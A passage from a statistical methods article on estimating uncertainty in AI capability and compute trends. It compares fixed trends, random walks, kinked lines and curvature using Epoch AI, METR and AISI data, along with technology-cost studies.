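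Fixing ρ at 0.45 and using flat priors changes the five-model doubling time only from 118 to 115 days, but widens the 95% interval from 76–257 days to between 59 days and about five years. The correlation alone would raise the standard error by only 8% if the scatter stayed the same. Most of the widening occurs because alternating residuals are unlikely under positive autocorrelation, so the estimated scatter rises from 0.31 to 0.51 doublings. Five points are too few to test the assumed ρ, and the upper end of the interval depends almost entirely on it.

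### A check on algorithmic progress

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, checked explicitly for correlated errors. They estimated how quickly better algorithms had reduced the compute needed to reach a given performance, using about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They modelled each one's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, as

loss = A·N^(−α)·e^(−α′t) + B·D^(−β)·e^(−β′t)

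where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data and t is the publication date. The rates α′ and β′ measure how quickly the same N and D produce better results. Together with α and β, they determine how often algorithms halve the compute required.

Many of the AI models came from the same papers, including 14 from the paper on Meta's OPT models. In the main analysis, Ho and colleagues kept at most three per paper. As a check, they instead assumed a correlation of ρ between models from the same paper and zero between models from different papers, and estimated ρ along with the other parameters. They then resampled clusters of models 100 times.

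| Analysis | Time to halve the compute required | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| At most three models per paper | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 |
| Correlated errors within papers | 8.1 months | 2.9 to 13.8 |
| Ten best-predicting equations combined | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 |

The estimated ρ was about 0.45, which Ho and colleagues describe as not very strong. It is the correlation between models from the same paper rather than between successive models, so the factor for groups applies instead of (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). By the group factor, the 14 OPT models carry about as much information as two independent models, and three models from one paper carry as much as 1.6, so the three-model limit discards little information.

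The two central estimates are close, but the intervals differ more when expressed as growth rates than in months. The main analysis gives 0.84 to 2.7 halvings a year, while the analysis with correlated errors gives 0.87 to 4.1, an interval almost 80% wider. Some of the extra width may be simulation noise, since only two or three of 100 draws lie beyond each end of a 95% interval. The check also leaves out correlation between successive papers from one laboratory, or between papers that adopted the same method. The choice of equation made a larger difference, as the last row shows.

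These estimates describe language models up to 2023. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues used their capability scores to estimate that the compute needed for a given capability was falling about 6x a year (range 1x to 50x), or halving every 4.6 months. Most of the uncertainty came from how much extra compute raises capability, which they estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models with four models each. The first two families gave central estimates of 5x and 4x a year, and Llama 3.1 gave 20x.

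Each family's interval comes from the ordinary standard error of a regression on frontier models over time, which assumes that the residuals are not autocorrelated. For the first Llama family, this gives roughly 2x to 14x a year before rounding. If the residuals had an autocorrelation (ρ) of 0.45, the range would be about 1x to 27x.

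## Fixed trend or random walk with drift

The effect of an autocorrelated error normally fades over later releases. If the autocorrelation is 1, the effect never fades, and all later AI models build on the shifted level. Such a series is a random walk with drift. It can look just like a fixed trend on a chart, but the interval for its growth rate is much wider.

### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

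The two models are

fixed trend: y_t = a + b·t + e_t

random walk with drift: y_t = y_(t−1) + b + n_t

where y is an ECI score or the logarithm of a quantity such as compute, b is the growth per step, and e and n are random errors. Substituting the random walk into itself repeatedly gives

y_t = y_0 + b·t + n_1 + n_2 + … + n_t

So a fixed trend has one error at each date, while a random walk has the sum of all the shocks so far.

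Suppose the frontier normally rises by 14 ECI points a year, and a new model scores 3 points above the trend. Under a fixed trend with independent errors, the forecast for a year later doesn't change, so the expected gain over that year is 11 points. Under a random walk with drift, the expected gain is still 14 points, so the forecast rises by 3 points.

Both a fixed trend and a random walk with drift are plausible for AI. Developers don't forget a better training method, so its effect on the frontier should last. But a lucky test result doesn't raise the next model's score, and a model that comes out a month early may just leave a longer gap before its successor. Real series probably contain both lasting and temporary errors.

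### Spurious precision

Under a fixed trend, the deviations from the line are stationary: their average and spread stay the same over time. A random walk is non-stationary. If each shock has standard deviation σ, the accumulated shocks have variance tσ² after t steps, so the series tends to wander further from its starting trend. This is hard to see in a least-squares fit because the fitted line follows the wandering.

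Granger and Newbold (1974) simulated pairs of unrelated random walks and regressed one on the other. The usual test found a significant relationship about three-quarters of the time. Durlauf and Phillips (1988) proved that when a random walk is regressed on time, the t-statistic of the slope grows without limit as the series gets longer, even if the true drift is zero.

For n evenly spaced points from a random walk, the true variance of the fitted slope is 1.5(n² + 1)/(n + 2) times the average variance that the usual formula gives. The usual standard error is therefore too small by a factor of about 2.9 with 7 points, 5.2 with 20 and 10.8 with 80. The slope is still a reasonable estimate of the drift.

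The natural estimate of the drift is the average step. The intermediate values cancel when we add up the steps, which leaves

estimated drift = (last value − first value) / m

for m steps, with a standard error of σ/√m. Plotting more models within the same period barely helps. If we split each quarter into three months, there are three times as many steps, but each has a third of the variance, and the standard error of the yearly growth rate stays the same. Only a longer period reduces it.

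### Seven quarters of the ECI

The table lists the highest ECI score at the end of each quarter, taken from one Epoch AI table, along with a least-squares line.

| Quarter end | Leading model | ECI | Step | Line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | | 137.86 | −1.26 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.1 | 141.19 | +1.51 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.9 | 2.2 | 144.51 | +0.39 |
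| June 2025 | o3-pro | 148.0 | 3.1 | 147.83 | +0.17 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.0 | 151.15 | −1.15 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.7 | 4.7 | 154.47 | +0.23 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9 | 3.2 | 157.79 | +0.11 |

The fitted line rises 3.32 points a quarter, or 13.3 a year. The squared residuals add up to 5.46, so the residual standard deviation is √(5.46/5) = 1.05 points and the standard error of the slope is 1.05/√28 = 0.20 points a quarter. With five degrees of freedom, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors either side of the slope, from 11.3 to 15.3 points a year.

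For the random walk, the average step is 3.55 points a quarter, or 14.2 a year. The steps have a standard deviation of 1.57, so the standard error of their average is 1.57/√6 = 0.64 points a quarter. The 95% interval is 7.6 to 20.8 points a year. This is more than three times as wide as the interval from the fitted line, although both come from the same seven numbers.

Adding all the other models from these 18 months would improve the estimate of σ. At best, this would reduce the multiplier from 2.57 to 1.96 and narrow the interval to 9.2–19.2. Halving the standard error would require six years of data.

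A random walk gives an even wider interval for the five METR models in the running example. The estimated drift, which allows for their uneven release dates, is 0.0088 doublings a day, or one doubling every 113 days. The 95% interval runs from −0.0065 to 0.0242, so horizons might be doubling every 41 days or shrinking. This is too pessimistic, because the random walk treats Claude Opus 4's shorter horizon as a permanent setback for the whole field, when it was only one developer's model scoring below another's. A random walk makes more sense for the level of the frontier than for a list of individual models.

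### Can the data choose between them?

The Durbin–Watson statistic divides the sum of the squared changes between successive residuals by the sum of the squared residuals. In a long series, it is close to 2 if the errors are independent and close to 0 if they persist. Here it is 12.69/5.46 = 2.3, close to the average of 2.36 that independent errors would give with seven evenly spaced points. This favors the fixed line, but only weakly, because a random walk would also give 2.3 or more about a quarter of the time.

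Unit-root tests address the question more directly. A unit root is an autocorrelation of exactly 1. The best-known test, the Dickey-Fuller test, regresses each step on time and the previous level. If the series keeps returning to a line, a level above the line tends to be followed by a smaller step, so the coefficient on the level is negative. Under a random walk, the true coefficient is zero.

The coefficient for the ECI series is −1.32, with a t-statistic of −3.9. This does not reject the random walk at the 5% level, which would require a t-statistic below roughly −4.6 with so few points. The threshold is stricter than in an ordinary regression, where −3.9 would be significant, because the statistic tends to fall well below zero under a random walk.

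Failing to reject a random walk is not evidence for one. Some other tests take a fixed trend as the null hypothesis, and with a short series they usually can't reject it either. An analyst who runs only one kind of test may therefore just confirm the model that test assumes.

In a Bayesian comparison, the seven scores are only weak evidence for the fixed line over the random walk. With flat priors on the starting level and the growth rate, and the same default prior on the size of the errors, the scores are 1.35 times as probable under the fixed line as under the random walk. If the two models are considered equally likely beforehand, the fixed line ends up with a probability of 57%.

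#### Records cannot fall

Neither model quite fits a series of records, because a record can stay the same or rise but never fall. This hardly matters at quarterly intervals, since both fitted models give only about a 1% chance that the score drops in a given quarter. At weekly intervals, the score would fall 27% of the time under the random walk and 43% of the time under the fixed trend with independent errors.

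Normal shocks also can't reproduce the flat stretches that occur when one model leads for a long time. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, so a quarterly series starting in March 2023 would contain three steps of exactly zero. Leads have since been much shorter, with a median of about seven weeks.

Epoch AI counts any estimated score above the previous best as a new record, even if the difference is well within the margin of error. A model whose score is too high by luck can therefore take the lead and keep it until another model beats the inflated score. The next increase in the record is then likely to be small, which makes the series look more like a fixed trend than the underlying capabilities do.

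### How forecast errors grow

To forecast a random walk τ steps ahead, we start from the latest value and add τ times the estimated drift b̂. The actual value will be the latest value plus τ times the true drift plus τ new shocks, so

forecast error = τ(b − b̂) + n_1 + … + n_τ

where the shocks are now future ones. The estimated drift has a variance of σ²/m, so the first term has a variance of τ²σ²/m. The τ new shocks have a combined variance of τσ². The drift estimate uses only past shocks, which are independent of future ones, so the variances add up:

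variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The new shocks add more uncertainty to the forecast than the uncertain drift does until the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data go back (τ = m). The two contributions are equal at that point, and the drift contributes more beyond it.

For September 2026, two quarters after the last score in the table, τ is 2 and m is 6. The forecast is 157.9 + 2 × 3.55 = 165.0. Its standard error is 1.57 × √(2 + 4/6) = 2.57, and the 95% prediction interval is 158.4 to 171.6. The fixed line gives 164.4, with an interval of 160.6 to 168.3.

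The random walk's interval widens faster than the line's. For March 2028, the random walk's interval is 168.8 to 203.8 and the line's is 178.1 to 190.6. The random walk's interval covers about two and a half years of progress at the average pace so far.

Epoch AI's own forecast uses a fixed line through the 13 reasoning models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026. Epoch AI refits the line to 500 bootstrap versions of the index and adds the scatter of models around the line. The 90% prediction interval is 162.0 to 170.8 for 3 September 2026 and 166.2 to 176.4 for 1 January 2027, so it widens by 15% over four months. The interval from a random walk starting at the last of those 13 models would widen by about two-thirds over the same period.

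Ho and colleagues made what they call a naive forecast by extending a straight line three years, to October 2028. They converted the result to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Permanent shocks would widen that interval further.

#### What one good forecast shows

Both models have forecast well so far. For June 2026, the random walk forecast a leading score of 161.5 and the line forecast 161.1. The actual leading score in the same table was 161.3. In September, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, which is inside both prediction intervals.

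A correct forecast favours one model only if the other gave that outcome a lower probability, and here the two models' forecasts were nearly the same. Astra's score is closer to the random walk's forecast and more probable under the wider interval. Adding the June and September scores to the Bayesian comparison lowers the probability of the fixed line from 57% to 48%.

Even that small shift depends on the index's scale. Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as it adds benchmarks and models, and GPT-5.4 Pro's score has since risen from 157.9 to 158.6. If re-estimation added half a point to Astra's score, the probability of the fixed line would be 52%.

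A researcher can combine the two models by weighting their September forecasts by the odds from the first seven scores, which gives a 95% interval of about 160 to 170. If it is only practical to use one model's interval, the random walk's is safer, because the usual standard error of the line is too small by a factor of 2.9 on average when the true process is a random walk. The random walk's standard error is about 2.6 times too large if the fixed line is right, which loses precision but is less likely to cause a bad decision.

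### Tests on 53 technologies

Many short series together can settle the question, even though a single one can't. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected the costs of 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester fibre and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. Most of the series were too short for unit-root tests, often with only 15 or 20 yearly values, so Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk model by checking its forecasts.

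They used hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date values that are already known. For each possible starting year, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast every later year in the series, up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts. They then divided each error by the estimated size of that technology's shocks, which put the errors for all the technologies on one scale.

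The forecasts overlap, so their errors are not independent. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), which applies the same method to forecasts based on cumulative production, also makes this point. Farmer and Lafond allowed for the overlap by simulating thousands of datasets with the same number and length of series as the real data, and making the same forecasts in each. They could then see whether the real errors were unusual.

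The errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, as the random walk predicts. However, the mean squared errors were about twice as large as a random walk with independent shocks would give, and the simulations clearly rejected that version. A better model lets each shock carry over partly into the next year's change:

y_t − y_(t−1) = b + v_t + θ·v_(t−1)

With θ = 0.63, which gives successive changes a correlation of 0.45, the predicted errors matched the real ones at nearly all horizons. Farmer and Lafond chose this value to fit the errors, but there was no guarantee that one value would fit 20 horizons at once. Averaging the separate estimates for each technology gave a θ of only 0.25, which they attribute partly to the difficulty of estimating θ from short series. They used the same θ for all technologies, which they think is probably not quite right.

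The extra correlation widens the range of likely outcomes. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%, whereas their formula gives 1.3% with the same drift and volatility but independent shocks. For the ECI in September 2026, a θ of 0.63 would widen the interval from 158–172 to about 157–173, though the formula is only approximate with so few steps.

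Farmer and Lafond also compared their results with earlier work by Nagy and colleagues, who had fitted fixed trends to a similar dataset. The fixed trends gave less accurate short-term forecasts on average. We would expect this if shocks last, because a forecast from a fitted line doesn't account for how far the latest value is from the line.

These results support the random walk for AI only indirectly. The data are yearly costs rather than capabilities, and Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies knowing that their costs had fallen. Someone forecasting at the time would not have known to leave out nuclear power, whose costs rose. There was also some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

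In Farmer and Lafond's table, the yearly shocks are at least about half as large as the yearly improvement, even for transistors and hard disks. For the ECI frontier, the standard deviation of the yearly shocks is 3.1 points, only 22% of the yearly drift. AI progress may be unusually steady, or 18 months may be too short to include a large shock, in which case even the random walk's interval is too narrow.

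### Resampling the steps

The bootstrap for a random walk resamples the steps. For the six steps in the ECI table, the 95% percentile interval is roughly 10 to 19 points a year. This is narrower than the t-distribution's interval of 7.6 to 20.8, for the same reason as in the earlier small-sample examples.

For a forecast, each repetition needs two sets of draws. The first gives a new estimate of the drift, and the second gives τ future steps. The researcher multiplies the new drift by τ and adds the future steps' deviations from the average step. Leaving out the second set, which is an easy mistake, removes the τ term from the variance and would halve the standard error for September 2026.

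Resampling the observed steps doesn't require assuming that shocks are normal. All six steps are positive, so a path simulated by adding resampled steps never falls, and a series of record scores can't fall. However, the path also can't include a quarter without a new record or a step larger than the observed maximum of 6.1 points. If successive steps are correlated, the researcher can resample them in blocks.

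### A growth rate that drifts

A state-space model combines the fixed trend and the random walk, and can also let the growth rate change. It separates the observed score from an underlying level that nobody observes directly:

observed score = level + temporary error

new level = old level + growth rate + level shock

new growth rate = old growth rate + rate shock

Each kind of error has its own standard deviation. The model is a fixed trend if the level and rate shocks are zero, and a random walk with drift if the temporary errors and rate shocks are zero. Rate shocks let the growth rate vary gradually rather than change once at a particular date.

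A Bayesian version puts priors on the three standard deviations and samples them along with the level and growth rate at every date. The posterior averages over the possible mixtures of fading and lasting errors. In a short series, maximum likelihood often estimates one of the standard deviations as exactly zero even when the true value is positive, and the resulting interval leaves out that source of uncertainty.

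Seven scores are too few to determine three standard deviations, so the priors matter a lot. Evidence from outside the series helps, such as Epoch AI's intervals for individual models, which roughly indicate the size of the temporary errors. There is no such direct evidence on rate shocks, which have the largest effect on long forecasts.

Suppose the growth rate changes each quarter by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 points a quarter. After a year, the rate would typically have moved by 1 point a quarter, or 4 points a year. The table compares the effect of these changes on a forecast with the effect of level shocks the size of those in the ECI example. It leaves out uncertainty about the current level and growth rate.

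| Quarters ahead | Standard deviation from level shocks | Standard deviation from rate shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 8 | 4.4 points | 5.9 points |
| 20 | 7.0 points | 24.8 points |

Rate shocks hardly matter over two quarters, but over five years they outweigh everything else because each one changes all the later steps. A prior that seems harmless when the model is fitted to 18 months of data can therefore largely determine a five-year forecast.

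Farmer and Lafond's forecasts of technology costs kept improving as they lengthened the window from 4 to 16 yearly changes, roughly as they should if growth rates are constant. If growth rates drifted a lot, old data would be a poor guide to the current rate, and forecasts based on a short recent window would do best. Drifting rates can also make squared errors grow faster than τ², but Farmer and Lafond saw no sign of this over 20 years. These results are a reason to choose a prior that keeps rate shocks small, provided AI progress is as steady as cost trends in the technologies they studied, such as transistors and polyester fibre.

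## Breaks and curvature in short series

Fitting a single line to a whole series assumes a constant growth rate. If the true rate changed partway, the line's slope averages the old and new rates, and its interval describes the uncertainty in that average, which may not match the true rate at any point in the series.

### The choice of window

A different starting year can change a forecast greatly. The last column below projects Claude Opus 4.5's November 2025 horizon of 320 minutes two years ahead, using each of three doubling times from METR's data.

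| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4x | 61 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x | 254 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17x | 1,570 hours |

The forecasts range from a week and a half of human work to more than nine months. The interval for the middle row, 107 to 161 days, excludes both other estimates because it reflects uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not from the choice of starting year.

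People usually pick a starting year after looking at the chart. Someone who starts in 2024 because growth seems to speed up then has in effect found a break by eye, and the standard uncertainty interval doesn't account for that search.

### Fitting a break

The simplest model with a break is a kinked line:

log₂ y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − k) + error

The growth rate is b before the break date k and b + c after it. For ECI scores, the model uses y instead of log₂ y. With k fixed, the model is an ordinary regression, so the researcher tries every allowed value of k and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals. A discontinuous fit also allows the trend line to jump at k.

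The seven quarterly ECI scores from the previous section have five possible break dates. With a single line, the squared residuals add up to 5.46. A kink in March, June, September or December 2025 lowers this to between 4.7 and 5.4, and a kink in December 2024 lowers it to 2.5. The best fit is therefore a slowdown in December 2024, from 21.7 points a year to 12.3.

This is weak evidence of a slowdown. Only one score lies before the kink, and the fitted line passes exactly through it. If the researcher had chosen December 2024 in advance, the change of slope would have a p-value of 0.09, so a change this large would occur 9% of the time without a break. But the researcher tried five dates and kept the best. If the scatter is known, at least one of the five dates would give a p-value that low about a quarter of the time without a break. By the same calculation, choosing the best of five dates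 raises a test's false alarm rate from 5% to about 14%.

Searching for a break is more likely to turn up a false one in a longer series, because there are more dates to search. False breaks are also more likely when errors persist from one observation to the next. For example, a random walk with drift has a constant underlying growth rate, but its random movements can easily look like a change of slope.

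### The last segment

Readers care most about the growth rate after the latest break, but the data determine that rate least precisely. A shorter period contains fewer models, spread over less time. If releases come at a steady pace, the standard error of a slope is proportional to 1/T^1.5, where T is the length of the period. The slope estimated from the last quarter of a series therefore has eight times the standard error of the slope estimated from the whole series.

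The change in slope is also hard to estimate. For a long, evenly spaced series with a kink in the middle, the standard error of the change is four times that of the slope of a single line fitted to the whole series. If the kink comes three-quarters of the way through, it is about six times as large.

For example, Epoch AI found in a 2024 analysis that training compute for notable models had grown 4.1x a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. For the period after February 2022, when its previous study appeared, the estimate was 4.4x, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. Measured in doublings a year, the second interval is 9.5 times as wide as the first. The rule above predicts a factor of 16, and the difference is probably due to more frequent releases in recent years.

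The two central estimates are close, so Epoch concluded that the trend had held. The data are compatible with that, but also with growth having slowed to 2x a year or risen to 10x.

### Four shapes for training compute

Epoch also compared four trends for the notable models: a simple exponential, a kinked exponential, a discontinuous exponential, and a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Its dataset had 333 models that were highly cited, set a benchmark record, were historically important, or had many users.

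It judged the fits in two ways. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for each parameter to a measure of misfit, and lower values are better. For a trend with normal errors it is, apart from a constant,

n·ln(sum of squared residuals / n) + p·ln n

with n models and p parameters. Ten-fold cross-validation splits the data into ten parts and predicts each part from the other nine. Epoch repeated the analysis on 1,000 bootstrap resamples. It chose the break with the lowest BIC each time, and required at least ten data points on either side.

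| Shape | BIC relative to simple | Resamples preferring it to simple | Prediction error | Latest growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0 | | 3.27 | 4.1x (3.7x to 4.6x) |
| Kinked | +6.2 | 42% | 3.27 | 5.6x (3.9x to 107,494x) |
| Discontinuous | +9.5 | 46% | 3.28 | 4.6x (2.4x to 162 million x) |
| Hyperbolic | +2.7 | 24% | 3.24 | Keeps rising |

(The tables in Epoch's appendix label these intervals 90%, but the accompanying text calls them 80%.)

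The upper limit of 107,494x a year comes from resamples that put the break near the end of the series. The interval for the break date runs from November 2013 to October 2023, and a break in October 2023 leaves about seven months of data after it. The prediction errors appear to be in squared orders of magnitude, so a typical model lies a factor of about 65 above or below the line. With ten such models spread over seven months, the slope has a standard error of roughly 3.3 orders of magnitude a year. Growth of 107,494x a year is 5.0 orders of magnitude a year, which is less than one and a half standard errors above the usual 4x.

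The ten-point minimum helps less in a bootstrap because a resample can contain the same model several times. Unless Epoch counted distinct models, ten rows could represent only six or seven models.

#### Frontier models and two AlphaGo systems

The evidence for a break is much stronger among frontier models, which Epoch defined as those in the top ten by training compute at release. A simple trend gives growth of 5.3x a year since 2010, but a kinked trend was selected over the simple one in all 1,000 resamples. The best estimate for the date of the kink was January 2018, after which growth slowed.

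How much growth in training compute slowed depends on whether the analysis includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. These two Go-playing models used very large amounts of compute in 2017, mostly to simulate games. Epoch excluded them from its preferred analysis because it considered them atypical.

| Growth after the 2018 break | Without the AlphaGo systems | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Kinked | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) |
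| Discontinuous | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) |

Both systems came out before the break but still lower the estimated growth rate after it. The two parts of a kinked line must meet, so high points just before the kink raise the starting level of the second part and flatten its slope. A discontinuous fit doesn't have this constraint, and its recent slope changes less. Over five years, 3.3x a year compounds to about 390-fold growth and 4.2x to about 1,300-fold.

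BIC and cross-validation can also rank fits differently. For Google DeepMind's largest models, a discontinuity had the better BIC in every resample, but the simple trend had the lowest prediction error in cross-validation, and Epoch kept the simple trend. Ordinary ten-fold cross-validation is a weak test of forecasting, since it usually predicts a model's value from models released both before and after it.

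#### Predicting GPT-4 from GPT-3

Epoch checked whether the trend would have predicted later models by extending it from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4x a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 5x gives 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. For Gemini Ultra in December 2023, the predictions are 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵, and the estimate is 5 × 10²⁵.

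Epoch had estimated the 4–5x rate partly from the same models it predicts well, so a fairer test uses only data from before GPT-3. Notable models had then grown 3.2x a year (2.7x to 3.8x) and frontier models 6.9x (5.9x to 8.0x). Extrapolating these rates would have put GPT-4 at about 8 × 10²⁴ or 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The actual rate from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 4.5x a year, outside both intervals. This comparison rests on two models, and GPT-4's compute is uncertain. A threefold error in it would change the 4.5x to 3.0x or 6.6x, but even so, anyone who had trusted either interval in 2020 would have been too confident.

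Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 (4x to 6x). That starting year roughly matches a break found in the 2024 analysis, in which growth among the top ten language models slowed from a much faster pace to 5.0x a year in mid-2020. The interval for the break's date ran from April 2019 to December 2021. A growth-rate interval calculated from a fixed starting year leaves out the uncertainty in that date.

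### Did benchmark progress speed up in 2024?

In their paper on combining benchmarks, Ho and colleagues fitted a line with a break to the scores of frontier models and estimated the date of the break from the data. The estimated date was April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. The ratio is 1.95, just under the threshold of 2 that they had set for detecting an acceleration.

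They also tested the procedure on simulated scores. When the pace of capability growth doubled, the procedure usually detected the change within two or three months. When there was no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. These false alarms make the quick detection less impressive, because a procedure that often reports acceleration will also report real acceleration early.

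Suppose that a doubling of pace has a 20% prior probability, and that the procedure always detects a real doubling but also raises an alarm in 38% of cases without one. The probability that an alarm reflects a real doubling is then 0.20/(0.20 + 0.80 × 0.38), or about 40%. Ho and colleagues call the method useful for monitoring but not definitive. Their simulations also assume one sudden break, while a real acceleration might be more continuous.

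Their forecast from September 2024 fell slightly short. They deliberately chose that date as a worst case, because reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before answering) were just arriving. The result illustrates how a break can affect a forecast, but it shouldn't be used to estimate the error from a typical starting date.

#### The years before the break

Epoch AI later extended the index back to December 2021. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, and advises caution with scores from before 2023.

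The caution matters because the comparison depends as much on the slow period as on the fast one. In the table published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best model of 2021 is Google's GLaM, which scored 109, with an interval of 89 to 116. GPT-4 reached 125.8 in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo reached 127.3 in April 2024. The frontier therefore rose about 13 points a year from GLaM to GPT-4, then less than 2 points a year over the next 13 months.

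If these scores are roughly right, the pace since April 2024 is close to the pace before GPT-4, with a pause in between. A series that began with GPT-4 would show a far larger acceleration than 90%. The early intervals are too wide to distinguish this pattern from a single steady rate before 2024.

#### Dating the break

The date of a break matters because people use it to identify the cause. Epoch finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024, soon after OpenAI released the first reasoning models. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* cites a piecewise fit that puts the change in February or March 2024, and treats this as evidence that reasoning models aren't the full explanation, since several models without built-in reasoning are already on the faster trend. The two fits use much the same measurements but place the break seven or eight months apart, so the break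 date alone can't show whether reasoning models caused the acceleration.

A researcher can avoid searching for a break date by splitting the models by a known difference. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, and compared this approach with seven other shapes, including a single line, a kinked line, a quadratic and a hyperbola. It tested them with an expanding window, fitting each curve to the data up to a certain date, predicting the scores of the next six months, then adding one observation and repeating. This is much closer to real forecasting than ten-fold cross-validation is.

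The split did best overall on three of four measures (the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks), with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. On the fourth, a set of machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML, a single line did best. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so that test had little power to find a break.

This is better evidence of an acceleration than a break whose date was found by searching the data, and the result held under four ways of selecting the data. However, Epoch chose the split in 2026, when it already knew how well reasoning models had done. The test periods also all fall in 2024 or later, so the three measures largely reflect the same event. Several accelerating curves predicted about as well as the split on any single measure, so the growth rate remains uncertain even if the acceleration is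 real.

### A break at the end of the series

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons on cybersecurity tasks. In November 2025, it estimated that they doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* These doubling times correspond to growth of 2.8x and 5.9x a year. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends.

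AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Two points are too few to tell, because a jump and a new growth rate are two unknowns. A line can pass exactly through both points, which leaves no residuals for estimating the scatter.

Measurement limits make breaks and curvature even harder to detect. Only six of AISI's tasks take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under a limit on how much text it could process, so the tasks can't show where its success rate begins to fall.

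AISI reports that the 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. This test checks whether one model drives the result. The range is not a confidence interval, and the true value can easily lie outside it. In the five-model METR example, leaving out one model at a time gives doubling times of 98 to 136 days, while the 95% interval is 76 to 257 days.

AISI also notes that METR's results imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for 80% horizons since late 2024. This agreement is some evidence that the estimate doesn't depend on the choice of tasks. It is weaker evidence about the trend, because both series contain many of the same AI models, so a lucky run of releases would raise both.

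### Curvature

Growth can also speed up or slow down gradually. The simplest way to allow for this is a quadratic:

score = a + b·t + c·t² + error

For the seven quarterly ECI scores, the estimate of c is −0.05 points per quarter squared, with a 95% interval of −0.40 to 0.30. The annual growth rate could therefore be falling by 13 points each year or rising by 9.5. The quadratic barely improves the fit, lowering the sum of squared residuals from 5.46 to 5.25, but it has a large effect on the prediction intervals:

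| Forecast | Straight line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 160.6 to 168.3 | 154.8 to 172.0 |
| March 2028 | 178.1 to 190.6 | 137 to 220 |

The lower end for March 2028 is impossible because the record was already 157.9 in March 2026. The straight line's interval is narrow because the model fixes c at zero, and almost none of that precision comes from the seven scores.

Jonas Moss found the same problem in METR's much larger dataset. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, he fitted the joint Bayesian model described earlier with four shapes for ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling. The dates below are when the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years of human work.

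| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss compared the fits by leave-one-out prediction, in which each fit predicts every observation from all the others and its score is the sum of the log probabilities it gave to the actual results. The four scores differ by at most about 6. That gap is weaker evidence than its face value, odds of 400 to 1, because the score sums over many attempts by a few AI models, and attempts by the same AI model are not independent evidence about the shape of a trend over time. The score also tests how well a curve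 fills gaps in the data, which all four do well, rather than how well it extends beyond the data.

A longer series helps a little. Kwa replied that METR's series goes back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When Moss added the earlier models, the curves' scores differed by only about 3. None of the smooth curves fit the visible kink around 2024 well, and Moss didn't try a kinked line.

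### Selection frequencies and probabilities

For notable models, a kinked trend was preferred to the simple trend in 42% of Epoch's 1,000 resamples. Epoch compared each of three alternatives separately with the simple trend, which is why their frequencies can add up to more than 100% (here, 112%). The frequencies therefore can't be the probabilities of competing explanations, and the 42% isn't the probability that growth changed.

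Bootstrap selection frequencies also tend to favour complicated shapes. If there is no break, a test at a date fixed in advance with a 5% false positive rate will still find one in 17% of resamples on average. This is because resampling adds random errors about as large as those already in the data, which doubles the variance of the test statistic. A selection frequency can show whether a conclusion depends on a few models, but it is a poor measure of whether the conclusion is true.

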